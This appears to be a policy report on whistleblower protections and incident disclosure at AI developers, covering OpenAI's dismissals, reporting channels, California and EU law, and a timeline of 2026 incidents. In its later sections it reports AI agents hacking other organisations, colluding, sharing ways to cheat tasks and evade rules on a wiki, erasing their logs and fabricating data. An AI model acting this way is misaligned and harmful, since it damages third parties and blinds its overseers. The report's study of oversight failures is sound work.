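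More facts may come out. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026)). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on other organisations, which he blamed on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). No court has tested the allegations, but the lawsuit could reveal internal emails that show how managers answered worried staff.

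### How a dismissal can silence other people

OpenAI's remaining staff have to decide what to say without knowing which account is true. Suppose an engineer is thinking of telling METR about a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. She sees a 5 percent chance that this will lead to a fix, which she values at 1,000 points, so the expected benefit is 50 points. She values her job and future shares at 5,000 points, and the conversation would take 5 points of effort. Before October she put the risk of dismissal at 0.2 percent. Her expected loss was then 0.002 × 5,000 + 5 = 15 points, which is less than the expected benefit, so she would have spoken.

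After the dismissals, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that OpenAI is telling the truth, in which case her own risk is still 0.2 percent. If it isn't, she puts the risk at 5 percent. Her overall risk is therefore 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 5 = 1.8 percent, and the expected cost is 0.018 × 5,000 + 5 = 95 points. She stays silent, even though she thinks the company is probably telling the truth. These numbers are invented, but they show how even a modest suspicion of retaliation can keep people silent when they have a lot to lose.

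She might hesitate even if she were sure that OpenAI was right, because she doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong and could break the same rule by accident. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI has a fair reason not to discuss individual employees in public, but it could explain the rule without revealing the evidence. Anthropic partly did this in October, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models.

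Some staff will also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI officially warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Neither case proves that the other was retaliation, but a worried employee could easily see a pattern.

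There is little evidence on how many staff have stopped speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is a party to the dispute, and colleagues who aren't afraid have less reason to contact him.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. This might give worried staff someone new to talk to, but one of the four, Apollo Research, can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. This arrangement would do very little for an employee who fears OpenAI finding out that she has talked to outsiders.

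Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment.

### Are AI researchers really silent?

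AI researchers can be very outspoken. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms. Even the researchers it dismissed wrote that, before their dismissal, they could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent experts. Balesni had posted Greenblatt's proposal in a chat channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist.

Many have also spoken in public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to Bloomberg's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to pace tech growth* (July 2026). Wang signed it, but so did many others, so her signature alone can't explain why she lost her job. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might escape human control and threaten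 humanity. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested, so the prospect of money didn't keep him quiet.

This is good evidence that staff at AI companies can argue about strategy, such as how fast to build more powerful models, but much weaker evidence that they will report a specific failure. Someone who signs a letter about the pace of AI needs no secret information, signs alongside a thousand colleagues, and doesn't have to accuse anyone of a mistake. The two employees who warned that nobody was monitoring OpenAI's tests had to criticise particular people's work, and probably few others knew enough to back them up.

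A company might welcome debate about the future of AI but react badly to an email that would delay next week's launch. Or managers might be glad to hear about a broken monitoring tool but resent an employee who campaigns against their plans for the next model. Balesni's work partly involved both kinds of concern, because he was arguing about strategy but his argument concerned model designs that OpenAI regards as secret.

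Resignations are also ambiguous. They show that people can criticise their former employers, which would have been riskier at OpenAI before it dropped the non-disparagement terms. But people who resign in protest have often tried to change things from inside first, as Leike had. When they leave, the company loses people who were willing to object, and the colleagues who stay may be happier with the company or just more cautious about objecting.

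Some current staff speak only anonymously. In late November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK, employees told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us".

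### The missing staff survey

No representative survey of whether staff at frontier developers report safety concerns appears to be public. The people who signed the July letter and those who spoke to Axios all chose to come forward. They may be more worried than their colleagues, which would make the companies look worse than they are. But the most frightened employees may not talk to anyone, which would have the opposite effect. We can't tell which effect is larger, and hearing from more volunteers wouldn't help us find out.

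An outside organisation would need to run any equivalent of the NHS Staff Survey for AI developers, sample staff at random from each company, and publish the response rate. The survey should ask separately about strategy and about specific failures. A useful question would be "In the past year, did you see a safety problem that you did not report?"

People might be afraid to answer that honestly, especially in a small team. Researchers have a method for this called randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer yes whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, they answer honestly. Nobody can tell what any particular yes means, but the overall share is still informative:

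share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 60 percent answer yes, the true share is about 20 percent. The method needs a large sample because half the answers carry no information. With 400 replies, the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 30 percent. That would be too imprecise to show a small improvement from one year to the next, but it would show whether hiding a safety problem is rare or common.

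## What channels and legal protection do staff at AI developers have?

An engineer at an AI developer who has a safety concern can raise it with her manager, another part of the company or someone outside. Company policy determines who inside the company reviews the concern. Whether the company can legally punish her for raising it depends heavily on whom she tells.

### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

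OpenAI published a revised version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026, so outsiders can see how a report is meant to be handled from start to finish. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, which means breaking the law or a company policy or creating a danger in the workplace, from AI safety concerns. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples in the policy include gaps in the checks before a launch, weak monitoring and new risks from a model's growing abilities.

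OpenAI expects staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions first, because judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in 2024. The line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance exchange messages with reporters without learning their identity.

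Compliance then discusses the concern with experts on the subject. The discussion is meant to check whether the right people are deciding if the model is safe and have enough information to do so, not to make that decision itself. If both conditions are met, Compliance can take no further action. If not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

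The two kinds of report get quite different treatment:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Normal discussions first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who handles it | An investigation team | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Main question | Did someone break the law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
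| First reply | Within two business days, as a target | No deadline |
| Later news | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline |

OpenAI promises a faster answer to someone who reports a colleague's false expenses than to someone who reports a dangerous model. An engineer who believes somebody intentionally broke an AI safety policy can also get the faster answer, because OpenAI counts that as misconduct.

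The procedure should help when a warning has never reached the people in charge, but much less when they have heard it and rejected it. For example, the two OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests had already taken their concern to top executives. Compliance could have closed the case after finding that the right people had made an informed decision. Nothing in the policy lets Compliance delay a test, whereas the independent engineers whom the Columbia board wanted at NASA could have refused to approve an exception.

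OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That standard is fair, since a research company couldn't function if every lost argument became a complaint, but the managers who approved the Challenger launch probably thought they had met it too.

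The policy bans retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, and a company does need to appraise people who have raised concerns. But a resentful manager could write a harsh appraisal and call it honest, and the person who raised the concern would have to show otherwise.

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. The authorities include regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and OpenAI specifically mentions the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. Journalists and outside safety researchers are not authorities, and OpenAI's examples of misconduct include leaks to the media, unauthorised disclosures to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. The policy could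 therefore protect an engineer who writes to the attorney general, but OpenAI could investigate her under the same policy if she sends the same message to METR, an outside safety research group.

### What other companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that compares AI companies' safety practices. In late 2025, it asked several companies 16 questions about whistleblowing for one edition of the index. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer them, and the published answers include none from Meta.

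| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Unpublished | Code of conduct public, internal policies unpublished | Unpublished | No answers |
| Does it cover safety concerns that break no specific policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only breaches of law | No answers |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified | No answers |
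| Does it protect former employees from retaliation? | Not selected | Yes | Yes | No answer | No answers |
| Are there deadlines for replies? | None at the time | No answer | Receipt in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | None | No answers |
| Could contracts limit what staff say publicly about safety? | Yes | No | Yes | No answer | No answers |

Anthropic told the institute that it expected to publish more soon. Google DeepMind gave the most generous answers on deadlines and said staff can go to a regulator if the company misses them. Outsiders cannot check Google DeepMind's answers because the internal policies are private.

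The institute asked whether each company's policy explicitly protects people who go to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the highest option, "Full", but its note mentioned only government agencies, and the policy it published soon afterwards gives no general protection for talking to a journalist. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also chose "Full", while xAI claimed to protect only reports to a competent regulator. xAI's policy may be weaker, or xAI may have read the question more literally.

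These answers describe written commitments, so a company could do very well on them even if nobody trusts its reporting line enough to use it. The Future of Life Institute also tries to cover practice by listing cases that have become public. One involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta who wrote a critical book about the company. A British MP said that she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

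A list of public cases can easily miss retaliation. The institute found no record of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but that may be either because neither company has punished anyone or because the people punished could not talk about it. It also found no new cases at OpenAI in the second half of 2025, less than a year before the disputed dismissals of October 2026.

To judge how well a channel works, an assessor would need to know how many concerns staff raised, how long they waited for an answer, what changed as a result, and how many staff suffered for speaking up. The National Guardian's Office collected some of these figures for NHS guardians, but no AI developer appears to publish them. Publishing the policy would be a much smaller step. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists this, alongside reminding staff of the policy every year, as an example of a healthy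 risk culture.

### California's two laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California law matters more than any other state's. Labor Code section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces, protects employees in every industry who report a breach of the law to a government agency, their boss or a colleague with authority to fix the problem. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the breach occurred, so they are still protected if they make an honest and sensible mistake. The protection applies even if reporting breaches is part of their job, which is important for safety researchers.

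An employer that retaliates may have to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies. This is small compared with the value of the shares that a dismissed AI researcher might lose. More importantly, the section covers only breaches of laws and regulations, which leaves out many of the risks that worry AI staff.

California tried to fill part of that gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that:

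- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk; or
- the developer has broken the Act's own rules on transparency and safety.

The employee can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

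A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a programmer on another team who notices the same danger might not. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late changes for narrowing who is eligible. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is also critical, but welcomes the requirements for a secure reporting channel and notices of staff rights.

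That channel applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must let covered employees anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and must give the reporter monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Every quarter they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except anyone the reporter has accused of wrongdoing. These terms are better than those in OpenAI's policy for AI safety concerns in general, because they include both a timetable and a route to the board. OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates, but the company must still provide them when a report meets the Act's conditions.

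SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after she writes to the attorney general, saying she broke its rules on messaging apps. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. As in the substitution test, much would depend on how the company had treated colleagues who used the same app.

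A judge can also order a temporary remedy before the case ends, and must consider whether the dismissal would scare other staff out of speaking up. This could have helped David Lochridge, whose complaint against OceanGate ended in a settlement before the authorities had finished investigating.

SB 53 does not cover less extreme dangers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising worries about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. A risk to children from a chatbot would not usually meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, so she probably couldn't use its rules on proof.

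### Europe, other states and Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects many more kinds of people than SB 53. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the Directive covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower. They can report possible breaches of EU law either internally or to an authority, even if it is unclear how the law applies. The EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act itself.

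Unlike California's laws, the Directive can also protect someone who goes public. It does so if the company or an authority has failed to act within the legal time limit, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authority might expose the person to retaliation or somebody might destroy the evidence. The person would have to judge whether one of these conditions applied.

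Some countries go further than the Directive requires. According to OpenAI's appendix, Irish law also covers actions that endanger health, safety or the environment. It may therefore protect an engineer in Dublin who reports a danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

A few American states also protect staff who report dangers that break no law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes an Illinois law that covers a good-faith belief that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking and name New York as the exception, so they seem to have overlooked Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws are general employment laws and don't require the danger to threaten 50 lives.

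Newer state AI laws add less for whistleblowers. Tam, in *United States*, reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

No federal law protects AI whistleblowers specifically. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover people who report a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger from AI. They would only need to reasonably believe that what they reported was true. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that former employees and independent contractors would qualify, and that people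 would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no financial rewards.

Its main advantage over SB 53 is that it doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have long been protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not limited that phrase to disasters.

Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill without a full vote, but it was still pending in November 2026. In June he and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the end of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The amendment will protect staff only if it stays in the final text. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will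 lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control.

Federal legislation could also take protection away. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but if Congress passed a version that overrode SB 53 and offered weaker protections, AI staff in California would be worse off.

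### A worked case

An engineer in San Francisco works for a large developer that has copied OpenAI's policy. She maintains the closed environment where the company will test a new model's hacking skills on Friday. On Tuesday she notices that one server can still reach the internet. She thinks the model might find this gap and break into other companies' computers, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's in July 2026. As far as she knows, nobody has broken a law or a company rule.

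She could tell her manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. The table shows what legal protection she would have in each case, and the last column shows what she would have if she worked in Dublin instead.

| She tells | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Company policy | Irish and EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Not protected, as nobody has broken a law | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Protected | Probably protected |
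| A regulator | Not protected, for the same reason | Protected if the danger is catastrophic and she picks the right one | Protected | Probably protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Only if the company has authorised it | Only in limited circumstances |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected, and may count as misconduct | Only in limited circumstances |

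Telling her manager is the obvious first step, because he can postpone the test or have someone close the gap before Friday. A regulator almost certainly couldn't act that fast. Most managers would thank her. If hers fired her instead, section 1102.5 probably wouldn't help, because she predicted a break-in rather than reporting one that had happened. The section does protect employees who refuse to take part in something that "would result" in a breach of the law, but she only thinks the test might result in one.

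SB 53 could protect her, since looking after the test environment probably makes her a covered employee. It is much less clear whether the danger counts as catastrophic. The Act covers cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, but only if they pose a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model gets out, and that 1 escape in 100 would do that much harm. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.2 percent. Many people would call this far too high for a routine test, but the Act doesn't define "material", and a judge might disagree, so her legal protection for an ordinary conversation with her boss could depend on a probability that nobody knows.

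An employee who goes to a regulator has to choose carefully which one. SB 53's whistleblower protections name the attorney general and federal authorities as recipients of reports, but not California's Office of Emergency Services, even though the Act requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

An outside evaluator such as METR might understand the problem better than any official, but neither California law mentions evaluators. An employee who spoke to one would be safe only if her employer had authorised the conversation, and she might not know how far that permission went. The dispute over the October dismissals is partly about this issue. Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI rejects this account.

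California law does not protect her if she tells a journalist. If she worked in Dublin, she might be able to argue that the danger was imminent, but that would be hard if she hadn't first told anyone who could stop the test.

The pending federal bill would help her most if she went to her manager or the government, because she would only need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific. Sayidali and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which an employee foresaw the Hugging Face attack and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee.

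She can strengthen her position under present law by reading her company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow one. If the company promised in its framework to isolate dangerous models during tests, the open server may break that promise and therefore the law. Both California laws would then protect her if she reported it to her manager or the attorney general, however small the likely damage.

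This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. When a draft report to California's governor seemed to suggest protecting only people who reported breaches of company policy, Bullock and Arnold warned in April 2025 that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by also protecting reports of danger, but the threshold for those reports is so high that the framework may often matter more.

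She could also look for a colleague who shares her concern. US labour law protects "concerted activity", which means two or more workers acting together over their working conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that this could cover some disputes over safety, such as how many people work on it or how the company treats whistleblowers. A faulty server is harder to describe as a working condition, unless the complaint is that staff get too little time to check it. A junior engineer with one ally also has much less power than top researchers, who the post argues hardly need the law because a company can't easily replace a dozen of them at once.

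### Secrets and safe ways to share them

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what staff disclose. If the engineer described the gap publicly before it was closed, attackers could learn how to get in. Her evidence might also include code valuable to competitors, or records of customers' conversations with the model. OpenAI (2026) bans current and former staff from revealing trade secrets and cites its technology's importance to US national security, but exempts legally protected disclosures.

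These are strong arguments against publishing the details, but weaker ones against telling an official who can keep a secret. California's older law does not make this distinction well, because section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. Almost any technical report from inside an AI developer could contain a trade secret, so an engineer might doubt that the section protects her even when she has evidence of a crime.

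SB 53's whistleblower rules have no such exception. Instead, the law protects secrets after a report arrives. Reports from covered employees are exempt from the state's public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing them to other parts of the government. From January 2027, the attorney general must also give the legislature a yearly summary of these reports, without names or secrets. These summaries will provide the first official count of warnings from AI staff in California, but they will leave out concerns that stayed inside a company.

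Bullock and Arnold proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on reports. They argued that companies would have less reason to fear leaks, and that staff would be more willing to risk reporting if they thought someone would use the information. California lets AI staff use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, which takes reports of all kinds of lawbreaking. This gives staff a safe place to send a report, but the person who reads it also needs to understand why a problem such as an unsecured server matters, and to know whom to contact quickly.

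Companies can also let outsiders see confidential information under a contract. Under its agreement with OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research will publish two reports on the company's models. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo can then explain how the missing details affect its conclusions, so readers would know that something was removed and how much it mattered.

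The engineer could follow the same principle. She could tell the attorney general that a test environment has an open connection to the internet and that her company plans to use it on Friday, without naming the server or sending any code. An official could ask the company about it with only that information. But if the company replied that the environment was secure, the official might need the details she withheld to tell who was right.

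## How openly do AI developers report their own systems' failures?

When an engineer reports that a model has misbehaved, her company must decide, much as she did, whether to tell the people affected and the public or say nothing. Several AI developers faced this choice in 2026, after their agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into or misused other organisations' systems.

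| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
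| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September | By 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Six cases in training and tests (OpenAI) | Up to August | 25 May to 9 August, for most | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press, after which Google confirmed it |

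The Hugging Face dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes the German wiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. SBS News covered the Medicare case in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The other two cases appear in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

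The developer disclosed first in only two of the table's six rows, and Anthropic did so nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after third parties had reported it, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Developers may be less open than the table suggests, because it can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed.

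### Finding out late

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. It had already reported the break-in to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. A monitoring alert prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate on 19 July, and the next day they found evidence that their models were probably responsible.

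OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise what had happened, and only one more to tell the public. A stricter deadline for disclosure would have made almost no difference. Better detection could have made a big one, because OpenAI's staff had already seen several warning signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and going online without permission.
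- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They shut it down and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. People had noticed the problem, but the warning either did not reach those leaders or did not alarm them. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response," although they look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and stopping the test in June might not have prevented the attack.

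Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their 91-page analysis covers the attack but not the warnings in May and June. According to Forlini, the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October fear that the company will use their dismissal to restrict METR's access further.

OpenAI plans to introduce a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, and clearer rules on who can pause a test or notify outsiders. Kroll and colleagues similarly advise agreeing in advance which concerns will be decisive. If such a list had existed in June, the team on call would not have had to judge an unfamiliar kind of event by themselves.

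OpenAI could also have used a tool it already had, the automated review system from its commercial products, which was not running during the tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on records of the attack, it found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

Failures are harder to detect in AI than in drugs or aircraft parts in one respect, because the models sometimes tried to erase or alter the records of their actions. They described these attempts very openly in their written reasoning, which supports the dismissed researchers' argument that developers should only build models whose reasoning people can read.

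Outsiders sometimes discover a failure first just because they look for one. The AI safety researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the German wiki in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The agents had used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding what they did.

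### Staying silent after finding out

OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks when the researchers published their findings on 4 September, and it confirmed the case the next day. The people who could have disclosed the case earlier already knew about it, so better monitoring would not have made it public sooner.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between one and three months to discover that its agent had accessed the portal in June, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic and Google were slow to notice their incidents or slow to report them without knowing when each company found out.

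OpenAI has given several reasons for its silence about the wiki, including that the activity was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The first point has some merit, since agents who edit a site that is open to everyone haven't broken into it. But they had taken over somebody else's site to help each other evade OpenAI's rules, and its owners might have wanted to know. The second point is weaker, because another case of the same behaviour shows that the first was not a fluke.

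OpenAI also argued that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour by AI models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). That was only partly true, because the safety rules of California and the EU both include duties to report incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how its practices fit those rules. The duties may not have covered the wiki incident, but they did not prevent OpenAI from disclosing it.

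Other reasons are less flattering. Reuters' sources said OpenAI's executives were preoccupied with the Hugging Face attack. Four people told Reuters that some staff wanted a wider investigation of the agents' activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Koch and his co-authors add that when members of Congress asked about other incidents, the company refused to tell them. They also quote Sam Altman's explanation for the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

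A company might also wait because it doesn't yet know enough, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a company can publish before it has finished investigating. Hugging Face announced the attack while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customers' data. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it added a detailed timeline on 27 July and on 30 July corrected an error about who had run one of the systems involved. By then OpenAI had published a short statement and seven bullet points of updates. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) compared these unfavourably with Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later.

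Delaying disclosure is easier to defend when the details would help an attacker. On 6 July, OpenAI privately told a software maker about one flaw in its software, which gave the maker time to repair it. But a company can announce that an incident has happened without revealing the flaw.

### OpenAI's new rules

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in which a model couldn't find earnings figures for a California county, so it made some up. Under the framework, an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it harmed no one and isn't part of a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). This means OpenAI will publish some near misses. Staff can flag possible cases, which safety and alignment teams then investigate.

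OpenAI admitted that it used to report less systematically and less often than it should have, according to *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. It had planned to collect several cases and publish them together. It now promises to publish a case even if it hasn't fully fixed the problem and isn't sure the problem matters.

The six cases are a baseline for judging that promise. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered most of them. The newest was discovered on 9 August and became public 38 days later. Another took 69 days, and at least three took 114. If the framework works, OpenAI should disclose the next cases much sooner after discovering them.

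Under the framework, OpenAI still decides which cases count. The company warned that the six reports were not a complete list, did not cover the full range of severity and did not show how often its models misbehave. Outsiders can learn from the reports what can go wrong, but they cannot tell whether OpenAI left out something worse.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report some incidents. The AI Act requires reports without undue delay, while the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days.

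| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; a stolen, altered or uncontrolled model that causes death or injury; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
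| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
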